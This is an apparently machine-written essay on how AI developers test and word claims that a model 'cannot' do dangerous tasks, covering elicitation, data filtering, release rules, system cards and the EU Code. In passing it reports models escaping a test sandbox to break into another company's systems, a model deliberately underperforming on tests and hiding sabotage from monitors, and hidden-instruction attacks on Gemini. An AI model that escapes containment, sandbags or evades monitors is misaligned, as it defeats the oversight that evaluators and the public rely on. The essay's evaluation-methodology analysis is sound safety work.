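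How much that matters depends on the harm. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can search for the passage could simply read it, in which case the model adds little. That defence works for facts that are easy to look up and understand, but it is weaker if the attacker needs help combining information from many sources, which a question about a single summary doesn't test.

Other experiments have used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of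 medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

A model that lacks some knowledge may still gain it quickly from fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers it took for a filtered model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A billion-parameter model trained with whole-document filtering needed about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel. They then added *suppression*, in which the developer regularly interrupts the original training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the figure about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about a ten-thousandth of the text in the original training.

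These figures look very different from the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment, partly because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the model as recovered when it was as good on average at predicting the next word of a medical paper. O'Brien and colleagues asked specific questions, and a model can learn the general style and vocabulary of a subject long before it can answer them. The models also differed in size, subject and filtering method. A developer who says that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore has to say what the attacker is trying to recover and how many tokens it takes.

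Developers can't assume that filtering out some of the training data on a subject will make a model ignorant of it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its performance in biology. Models can also learn from small amounts of text that remain in the data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through them. A developer's attempt to remove a subject is some reason to expect ignorance, but the developer still has to test what the model knows.

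### What a proof can establish

A proof can cover every case of a certain kind, including cases nobody has tried, so within its assumptions it needs no coverage premise. For example, Lawsen estimated that the full list of moves for a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi was more than four times Apple's token limit, so no model could have written it out in that format, whatever its weights or prompt.

The token limit rules out a full solution only in that format. With three pegs, there are only six ways to move a disk from one peg to another, so a single letter could stand for each move. At one token per letter, the whole solution would fit within the limit. A model could also avoid the limit by writing a short program that prints the moves.

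Mathematicians can prove more general limits on what a type of network can compute, often called *expressivity* results. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. In the standard design, this amount grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens so far, so a model that has to answer immediately after reading a question of *n* tokens does roughly *n*² steps of work in total. Computer scientists have proved that some problems can't be solved in that many steps but can be solved in, for example, *n*⁴. Any such model will give some wrong answers on these problems, no matter how it is trained.

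The proof no longer applies if the model can write out intermediate working, because each extra token adds calculation, or if it can run a program, because the calculation then happens outside the model. The theorem also guarantees only that the model fails on *some* questions, which may be longer than any that people would ask. Such a result can explain why a model makes mistakes when it answers without writing out its working, but an attacker has no reason to make it answer that way.

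*Formal verification* applies to a network with one particular set of weights. A verifier proves that for every input in a defined set, the network's output has a defined property. For a small network that steers a vehicle using a few sensor readings, the property might be that the vehicle never turns towards an obstacle less than ten metres away. The input set is defined by ranges of numbers and the property is a formula, so the claim is precise enough to prove.

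A claim such as "this model cannot help anyone break into a network" can't be written as a formula to prove, because whether a piece of text helps depends on the reader and the network. A developer could instead prove a simpler property, for example that the model never outputs a particular piece of attack code. But a user could still get the code, without making the proof wrong, by asking for it in two halves or in a cipher and reconstructing it afterwards. The proof would also apply only to the exact weights verified, so the developer would need a new one after any fine-tuning. The computing needed for verification also tends to grow steeply with the size of the model.

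It is often more practical to prove something about the model's surroundings, for example that a sealed computer has no route to the internet. Such a proof can support a control argument but not an inability argument.

### From a stated attacker to every condition

Worst-case fine-tuning with suitable tools can support a claim on the threat-model reading if the evaluators' resources clearly exceed the attacker's. The claim is stronger if the same methods have recovered locked abilities in similar models, and if the model also fails at much easier tasks. Filtering adds an independent reason to expect failure, at least for tasks that depend on specialised knowledge the attacker can't supply. A developer can achieve all of this when the attacker is a novice with a chat window and the developer can retest the model and withdraw it. When the attacker is a state with its own copy of the weights,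 the evaluators may have no advantage, and the developer has to rely on a very wide margin.

For a general-purpose model, none of this evidence supports an inability claim on the all-conditions reading. Safety cases treat fine-tuning as a condition, and unlimited fine-tuning could in principle replace every weight in the model. A claim about all conditions is therefore a claim about every possible model with the same architecture. Some proofs do cover every set of weights, but only by restricting the format of the answer or the amount of intermediate work, and those restrictions are conditions too. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have the same architecture as their unfiltered one, so enough fine-tuning could in principle turn a filtered model into the unfiltered one. On the all-conditions reading, it is therefore false that the filtered models cannot do something the unfiltered model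 can.

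## How do inability claims enter decisions to release a model?

A developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model has no evidence for an all-conditions claim, so it has to act on something weaker. Often the tests neither show that the model can do the dangerous task nor rule it out. What the developer does then depends on which of two rules it follows. One is to release the model without extra safeguards unless the tests show the dangerous capability. The other is to add safeguards unless the developer can rule the capability out. ("Safeguards" here means anything that limits the harm from a capable model, such as blocking certain requests, vetting users or protecting the weights from theft.)

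| What the developer has established | Release unless shown | Safeguards unless ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Neither | No extra safeguards | Safeguards |
| The model cannot do the task | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |

Under a "release unless shown" rule, the developer's claim that the model "cannot" do something needs to be true only on the tested-conditions reading. After fifty failed attempts, the tests have not shown the capability, so the release goes ahead. Weak elicitation makes release easier under this rule because it can miss a capability the model has.

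Under the rule "safeguards unless ruled out", the developer needs the threat-model reading and so has to defend the coverage premise. Weak elicitation should make an unrestricted release harder, because it casts doubt on that premise. The rule also has to specify an actor, because on the all-conditions reading nobody could rule anything out, and even a very weak model would need safeguards.

The rules lead to different decisions only if the developer distinguishes the two readings. If evaluators write "the model cannot do this" after fifty failures, and the people deciding on the release take this to mean that the capability has been ruled out, the middle row of the table no longer applies. A company that follows the second rule on paper will then make the same decisions it would have made under the first.

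Lawrence Chan of METR says in Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. Those scores were already rising, and on a test of fixing errors in laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

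### Three decisions in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards meant to stop people with basic technical training from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was capable enough to require ASL-3, but said that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible in the way it had been for earlier models. It did rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4, and a need for ASL-3 in the case of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, so even this precautionary decision included two inability claims.

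OpenAI made a similar choice in July for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and read a user's files. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The model belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. It was a new model, so the tools were not its only difference from o3, but the word "launch" covers both the tools and the weights. OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too, "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

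The verb "treat" records a decision without committing the company to a finding, which suits the middle row of the table well.

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable" progress through the key stages of making such weapons. That would be true of a model that gave working help with four stages out of five, and perhaps of one that gave full help on one try in three. The statement is enough for a release under the first rule, but under the second the developer would also have to ask who could succeed with partial help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's resources and skills to a ladder with some of the rungs already in place. A group that can already complete the fifth stage needs the model's help only with the other four.

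The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, states that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Later evidence on whether the models could have helped is mixed. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. This doesn't show that the companies were wrong to be cautious, because a developer that adds safeguards whenever there is a 7 per cent chance of danger should expect the danger to be absent 93 times out of a hundred.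 The trial's result is also a negative finding made with particular models and participants, so it may not hold for others.

### Where companies still claim inability

For some dangers, such as cyberattacks, the companies have stopped claiming inability. In July 2026, OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity but reported that they did not reach its top level, Critical. In August, OpenAI wrote of the unreleased Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and tightened its safeguards. By the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach Critical. The rule "release unless shown" would not have required the tighter safeguards in August, because Critical capability had not yet been shown.

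OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. To claim that a model is not Critical, a developer has to deny both. The conditions are demanding, so a model that meets neither could still be quite dangerous. For example, a model that could break into three well-protected systems, but not many, would not meet the first condition.

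An incident that summer showed that inability claims matter before release too. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The test was meant to measure what the models could do, but it was designed on the assumption that they could not escape. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that the company now requires even when its own staff use such a model, including monitoring that can alert a person to stop the work.

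Anthropic no longer claims that its strongest models are unable to help with known biological weapons. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic warns that the model's capabilities are advanced enough to be misused to "build dangerous bioweapons". Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

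Most of the remaining denials concern more extreme versions of the same dangers, or AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains three. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another from OpenAI, which found both of its November models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra High in "AI self-improvement". ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summarises a finding about Google's model that falls between two levels.

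| Danger | Model | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Developing new chemical or biological weapons | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "Falls short" of the CB-2 threshold, a judgement that Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty" |
| The same | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not CB-2, since it shares several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1 |
| New kinds of cyberattack | Claude Opus 5.5 | "No indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" |
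| Replacing AI researchers | Claude Opus 5.5 | "Far from substituting" for Anthropic's research staff |
| AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Sol | Does not reach High |
| Cyberattacks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Past the alert threshold, but not at the critical level |

None of these conclusions mentions tools, a computing budget or a number of attempts. The CB thresholds do specify people. Anthropic defines CB-1 as meaningful help for "someone with a basic technical background" making a known weapon, and CB-2 as functionally replacing the rare experts needed for a new one. Specifying these people is part of a threat-model claim, but the definitions don't specify how they might use the model.

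"No indication" is weaker than the other wordings, because it reports only what Anthropic's evaluators know.

Anthropic also uses the word "treat" in a new way here, writing that it treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities "but not CB-2 capabilities". When the evidence is unclear, it is cautious to treat a model as having a capability but incautious to treat it as lacking one.

### How close is "not yet"?

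Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2 illustrate an inability claim made near the threshold. Teams of experts spent 16 hours on a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

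The low feasibility scores are good evidence that the model doesn't replace rare experts under these conditions. But the teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to product features and tool use, not necessarily to the model. A well-resourced group could fix some of those problems. To that extent, the scores reflect the software around the model and are weaker evidence of what such a group could achieve.

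Mowshowitz, an independent writer who reviews these reports, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed either rule. He says the company gathers data and then decides by "vibes", and adds that the decisions are usually good.

Comparing each model with the last creates another difficulty. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement for Mythos 5 much less clear than before. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It then reached that verdict on Opus 5.5, partly because the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. Even if each comparison is sound, modest differences can add up to a large one. And if the verdict on Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the verdict on Opus 5.5 loses much of its support.

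The threshold can also change. According to the contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research since the previous report. A reader comparing two findings of "not CB-2" therefore has to check that both refer to the same CB-2 threshold.

AI may be close to the threshold for speeding up AI research. One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 5.5 was whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development, and it found no sign of this. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. With estimates this uncertain, "below 2" is a judgement about probability, and most of that uncertainty is lost when it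 is reported as a yes or no.

Anthropic's current policy, dated February 2026, puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This approach suits uncertain evidence better but gives outsiders fewer definite claims to check. Google DeepMind kept its thresholds, called critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes them as points at which a model "may pose" a heightened risk of severe harm without further mitigations. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed an alert threshold that lies below the critical level for cyber risk, so the company can report that a model is getting close to that level.

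### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's Code of Practice comes closer to the second rule, because companies that sign it have to justify a release. They agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and at least matches that of the relevant misuse actors. The Code suggests adjusting the computing budget, scaffolding and tools, and fine-tuning the model. Signatories also agree to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators by underperforming.

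Companies must add a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Code's reasons for the margin include underelicitation and later improvements in the model's capabilities.

Before putting a model on the EU market, a company has to send the EU's AI Office a model report. In it, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used and how it decided to proceed. It must also describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. If the justification is that the model cannot do something, the company has to describe the conditions under which that claim would no longer be true.

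The company has to update the report if something materially undermines the justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget and new evidence that the original tests do not generalise. If the company is making the change deliberately, it has to finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

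These duties fit the threat-model reading well, but they leave much of the judgement with the company, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The full report goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so a reader of a system card may never see the conditions the regulator sees.

### A worked decision

Suppose that the tests have left a 7 per cent chance that a criminal group could get the model to do a dangerous task, as in the earlier example. Let *G* be the cost of adding safeguards, including the value of legitimate work they would block. Let *H* be the harm they would prevent if the model is capable. Safeguards are worth adding, on average, if:

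0.07 × *H* > *G*, or *H* > *G*/0.07, which is about 14.3 × *G*

At a cost of $10 million, the safeguards are worth adding if they would prevent more than about $143 million of harm. A serious attack on a power grid could easily cost more than that.

If the person making the decision reads "the model cannot do this" as a certainty, the 7 per cent becomes zero. The condition is then 0 × *H* > *G*, which is false however large *H* is, so even a million deaths would not justify spending a dollar.

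Read correctly, the failed tests can still affect the decision. Before the tests, the chance that the model was capable was 20 per cent, and safeguards were worth adding if the harm they prevented, *H*, was more than 5 times their cost, *G*. After the tests, *H* has to be more than 14.3 times *G*. The tests therefore change the decision if *H* is between 5 and 14.3 times *G*. If *H* is larger than that, the developer should add safeguards despite the failed tests.

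The effect of the tests on the decision depends on how often they miss a capable model, which was 30 per cent of the time in the example. If they miss only 10 per cent, a model that fails them has a 2.4 per cent chance of being capable, and *H* has to be more than 41 times *G*. If they miss 90 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent, and *H* has to be more than 5.4 times *G*, which is barely higher than before the tests.

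Better testing may be cheaper than safeguards. Suppose *H* is 30 times *G*, and a second round of tests would have an independent 30 per cent chance of missing a capable model. Without the second round, the developer should add safeguards at a cost of *G*. If the developer runs it, there is a 95 per cent chance that the model fails again. The chance that the model is capable then falls to 2.2 per cent, so the developer can leave the safeguards out. The average cost, including harm from a capable model that both rounds miss, is about 0.68 × *G*. The second round is worth running if it costs less than about a third of *G*.

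Real safeguards seldom prevent all the harm. If they stop only half of it, the total harm must be about 29 times their cost before they are worth adding.

The burden the safeguards impose can also change. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, because the safeguards had stopped too many legitimate ones. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If the burden fell in proportion and the safeguards still prevented as much harm, they would be worth having whenever that harm was more than about twice their original burden. It is harder to check that they still prevented as much harm than that the burden fell in proportion.

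### When an approval lapses

A sound approval can stop applying when the product changes. Suppose a developer shows that no criminal group could get a model to break into a power company through an ordinary chat window. The developer releases the model on that basis and later gives it a web browser. The original claim is still true, but it covers only the conditions that existed at the time, so it would be a mistake to rely on it for the new product.

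Companies sometimes add to their reports for this reason. Four weeks after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Such an agent may have time for tasks that a user in a chat window would abandon. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-science model and includes separate tests for dangerous capabilities and a section on restricting access to trusted users.

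Letting customers fine-tune a model also widens the conditions under which an inability claim must hold. If the evaluators tested the model only with prompts, their result may not hold for a customer who can train it on a thousand worked examples. The claim may still hold if the evaluators fine-tuned the model at least as well as any customer could.

Publishing the weights makes the largest difference. It gives unlimited time with the model to actors whom the developer would never have accepted as customers. In the earlier example, there was a 7 per cent chance that the criminal group could succeed, but a 30 per cent chance that the model would succeed under at least one condition, including conditions the group could not achieve. If publication means that somebody can achieve each of those conditions, 30 per cent becomes the relevant figure. Preventing the harm is then worthwhile if the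 harm is more than 3.3 times the cost of preventing it. But anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so in practice the developer has to choose between publishing and not publishing.

Changing a model's safeguards affects control claims but not inability claims. For example, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks, any claim about what users could get from the model with the blocks in place had to be justified again.

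*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, shows how much the two kinds of claim can differ. It covers four versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. With refusals left out of the score, all four got about 59 to 62 per cent on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline was 21.6 per cent. But an early version without the external filters refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while the versions with full safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that also refused every time.

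Two weeks before the release, the claim "the model will not help with this" was true of some versions of the model and false of others, though what they could do hardly differed.

### Is a limited claim plus monitoring enough?

Developers can reply that no amount of testing would satisfy someone who wants a claim about every condition. On this view, the honest course is to make a limited claim, monitor how people use the model and respond when something unexpected happens. They can point to cases where monitoring has worked. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Monitoring may reveal methods that evaluators would never have thought of, because it records what real users try.

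Stricter rules also have drawbacks. The requests that Fable 5 wrongly blocked came from people doing ordinary biology, and some of that work might have led to treatments. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can also partly reverse a mistake by closing an account, restoring a filter or withdrawing the model.

Critics can accept all this and still object to the timing, because monitoring usually detects misuse after it has begun, and the developer cannot take back an answer that somebody has already copied. Monitoring works best against harms that need many sessions, as a long cyberattack or weapons project probably would, and worst where one answer supplies the missing step. It doesn't work at all once people are running the weights on their own machines.

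Monitoring also depends on an inability claim. If the concern is that the model itself will cause harm, the monitor is useful only if the model cannot evade it. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, if a model can underperform unnoticed, its failed tests are weaker evidence of inability, and monitoring it is less reliable. In the worked decision, this ability would raise the 30 per cent chance that the tests miss a capable model.

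Anthropic's safety argument has a similar dependence. The misalignment case in the August *Risk Report* begins with the claim that the company's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and the first limitation listed is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Another claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", a completeness claim of the kind Barrett and colleagues want developers to state and defend.

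The critics' objection is strongest when a developer uses monitoring in place of the coverage premise but cannot say what the monitor would miss. The developer can measure this by planting known examples of misuse in its records and counting how many the monitor finds, and how quickly. Finding nine out of ten within an hour strongly supports releasing a model whose misuse would take weeks, but gives very little support for releasing one whose misuse would take a single conversation.

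## How should a claim of inability be worded?

A developer can test a model well and still mislead people with a one-line summary of the results. The conditions may be somewhere in the report, but a reader who sees only "the model cannot do this" has no way to recover them. The simplest remedy is to put them in the claim:

> We are [confidence] that [actor], with [access and tools] and [budget and number of attempts], has less than a [success rate] chance of using [weights] to do [task] before [end date]. The relevant conditions we did not test are [list].

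The actor, access and budget together define C, the set of conditions that matter for the decision. The list at the end gives the parts of C that the evaluators know they left out. The developer relies entirely on the coverage premise for those parts.

### Rewriting a sentence

Suppose a model with a browser and a command line has tried and failed fifty times to break into a test network. The draft report reads, "Our model cannot break into company networks."

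The evaluators first change "our model" to "the weights we released as Model M on 1 March", so readers can tell the claim doesn't cover later updates.

The draft also leaves out who is using the model. The evaluators are worried about five criminals who have $3,000, a month and no professional hacking experience, so they make these people the subject of the sentence. This change rules out the all-conditions reading. It also separates what the model can do alone from what people can do with it, and shows that the tests, in which the model worked alone, didn't measure the latter.

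"Break into company networks" could mean anything from reading one employee's email to controlling every machine. The evaluators replace it with "take administrator control", which counted as success in the test, and limit the claim to networks defended at least as well as the test network. Readers can now see the inference from the proxy task to the real one.

The claim next specifies access through the developer's own interfaces, with a browser and a command line but no fine-tuning. The evaluators add "with all refusals and filters off" so that nobody mistakes an inability claim for a control claim. Mentioning the interfaces also makes clear that the claim doesn't cover stolen weights.

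The budget causes more trouble, which readers could not see from the draft sentence. At $10 an attempt, $3,000 buys 300 attempts, and the group needs only one success. The evaluators decide that the group's chance of getting in even once should be below 5 per cent. Showing this by counting failures would take about 17,500 failures and cost about $175,000, but they have only fifty. Fifty failures are compatible with a success rate of 5.8 per cent, at which the group would almost certainly get in.

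Suppose the evaluators then fine-tune the model on similar networks, and it still fails, even on much easier ones. Given all the evidence, they put the chance that their claim is false at 10 per cent. This figure is easy to confuse with the 5 per cent, which is the upper limit on the group's chance of success if the claim is true.

An end date stops readers from taking a claim about this year's scaffolding as a claim about next year's. Finally, the list of untested conditions makes it clear that the evaluators know of no condition that works, which is weaker than knowing that none does. The result is:

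> We are about 90 per cent confident that five criminals with $3,000, a month and no professional hacking experience would have less than a 5 per cent chance of using the weights we released as Model M on 1 March to take administrator control of a company network defended at least as well as our test network. This estimate allows for 300 attempts through our own interfaces, with a browser and a command line but no fine-tuning, and with all refusals and filters off. The claim holds until 1 September, or until we give the model new tools. We know of three relevant conditions we did not test, which are a person guiding the model, several copies working together, and software that keeps notes between attempts.

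A reader may well think 90 per cent is too high, because nobody tested the model with a person guiding it, which is how the criminals would use it. With the original sentence, a reader could have raised that objection only after reading the whole report.

### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum version, and most also have a fuller version that earns full credit.

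Many of the criteria match parts of the sentence above. The report has to describe the type of actor, which in the example answer is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. It also has to identify the version of the model tested and state whether that version is the one released. For full credit on elicitation, it must give the limits on time or tokens.

Developers must also report results under major variations in the conditions, such as different tools, or state that they tested none. In an invented example, a model scores 47.3 per cent under standard conditions, 52.6 per cent with extra scaffolding, and 63.7 per cent with the scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. Reporting all three figures makes it clear that the first is not the model's limit.

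McCaslin and colleagues want a forecast instead of an end date. The developer would estimate how much better elicitation could improve the model over the next three to six months and, if it publishes the weights, over 12 to 24 months as well. They also want the developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. That statement doesn't fit in the sentence form, but it would answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind.

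STREAM doesn't require a report to list relevant conditions that nobody tested. It also sets requirements for the report's contents but not for the wording of its conclusion. In one example answer, a score below 60 per cent "would clearly indicate that the capability of concern was not present". The surrounding text gives sensible reasons for this, including that the multiple-choice test is probably much easier than real laboratory work. But someone who quoted only the conclusion would be claiming, without qualification, that the model lacks the capability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

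Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which include describing elicitation in enough detail and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

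In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. Since o3 was no better than o1 only on the easier format, the description of the task has to include the format.

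All three reports came out before STREAM, so they show only what companies were already doing. No developer appears to have announced that it follows the standard.

### What the evaluators had access to

Charnock and colleagues classify the access developers give outside evaluators. With *black-box* access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds things like token probabilities and fine-tuning, and *white-box* access adds all of the model's internal calculations. The taxonomy also covers how much time evaluators have and what information they receive, such as details about training data. The lowest of its three overall levels, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information and at least 20 business days.

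A label like AL1 could replace part of the list of untested conditions, because it means that the outside evaluators had no opportunity to fine-tune the model. It doesn't cover the actor, the task, the success rate, the confidence or the end date. But the same vocabulary would also work for describing the actor's access. Readers could then easily see the mismatch if a claim is about attackers with grey-box access and the evaluators had only black-box access.

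Charnock and colleagues based the lower levels partly on what companies had already provided, so those levels were bound to overlap somewhat with current practice. Even so, the outside evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got far less time than AL1 specifies. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access to a closed model.

### From measurement to claim

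In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) closely reads a handful of company documents and concludes that a public statement of a result must still show the object tested, the comparator, the threshold, the state of the safeguards, the kind of attack and the remaining uncertainty.

Claims about uplift need a comparator, which the sentence form above lacks. "The model cannot significantly help a novice" means little until we know whether the novice would otherwise use a search engine, a textbook or another model.

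Samadi shows that the kind of attack matters too, using Google DeepMind's tests of hidden instructions, which attackers place in emails or web pages to take control of a model that reads them. Prompts designed against Gemini 2.0 worked 92 per cent of the time on that model but only 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers designed new prompts against Gemini 2.5, one method succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time. A claim that attackers could rarely take control of Gemini 2.5 would have been true only for attackers who reused old prompts. The description of the actor should include whether the actor can adapt.

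| Part of the claim | McCaslin and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Samadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, and how they differ from the released ones | Partly | Yes |
| Actor | Yes | No | Partly, through the kind of attack |
| Access and tools | Yes, for the tests | Yes, for outside evaluators | Mainly whether safeguards are on |
| Budget and attempts | Yes, for the tests | Only the evaluators' time | Partly, in examples |
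| Task and success rate | Task and score | No | Threshold and comparator |
| Confidence | In the score, not the conclusion | No | Yes, but without a number |
| End date | A forecast instead | No | No |
| Untested conditions | Only whether variations were tested | Partly, through the access level | Partly, as remaining uncertainty |

Samadi's principles are not a standard that a company could sign up to. Official guidance is moving in a similar direction but does not specify how to word claims. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary US guidelines in January 2026. According to Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), the draft calls for evaluators to qualify their claims. In July, NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation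 of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends defining in advance what a test measures, partly because this "bounds the scope of the claims", and acknowledging what it excludes. It leaves the interpretation of results to others.

Some evaluators have gone further than the developers. SecureBio has adopted a standard called AEF-1, under which it discloses the model versions, tools and time it had for each assessment. If these were insufficient, it also explains how that probably affected its judgement of the risk. But this commitment doesn't bind the company that writes the system card.

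### Objections to scoped wording

Decision-makers may object that they don't have time for this. The rewritten claim is about 120 words long, and the original was seven.

That is still short compared with the documents it would go into. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 is 124 pages long, and Samadi argues that such reports need a clearer structure more than extra length. Much of the claim also needs stating only once, so a report with ten inability claims can describe the actor and the tools at the start and then give a table with one row per claim. For a very weak model, a single line may be enough.

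A harder objection is that journalists, executives and other developers will quote the first half of the sentence and drop the rest. OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o's persuasiveness shows how easily this could happen. The headline rating was "Medium", but the model had only "marginally" crossed the threshold, and only in text. Its articles and chatbots were more persuasive than human writing in three of twelve comparisons, but they were not more persuasive overall. Samadi expects people to remember the label longer than the qualifications. That seems right, though nobody has measured it here.

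Some inability claims are more likely than others to stay true when shortened, though no wording can stop a determined summariser from distorting them. A writer can test a claim by deleting its qualifications one at a time and checking whether the rest is still true. "The model cannot break into company networks, under the conditions in section 4" is unsupported without its second half. "The model failed all fifty attempts at our test network" can be shortened to "the model failed" and still be true. Developers write their own headlines, tables and press releases, so they can supply a short version before somebody else does, such as "probably beyond a small criminal group until September". Where it can, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

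The last objection is that someone who wants to misuse the model might use a list of untested conditions to decide what to try.

The risk depends on how specific the list is. Attackers would learn nothing new from "longer attempts and better software tools", but an exact prompt that had nearly worked might save them weeks. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave sensitive details out of the report, share them with an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. When SecureBio removes something from its own reports, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions, and it doesn't let developers remove results just because they are unfavourable.

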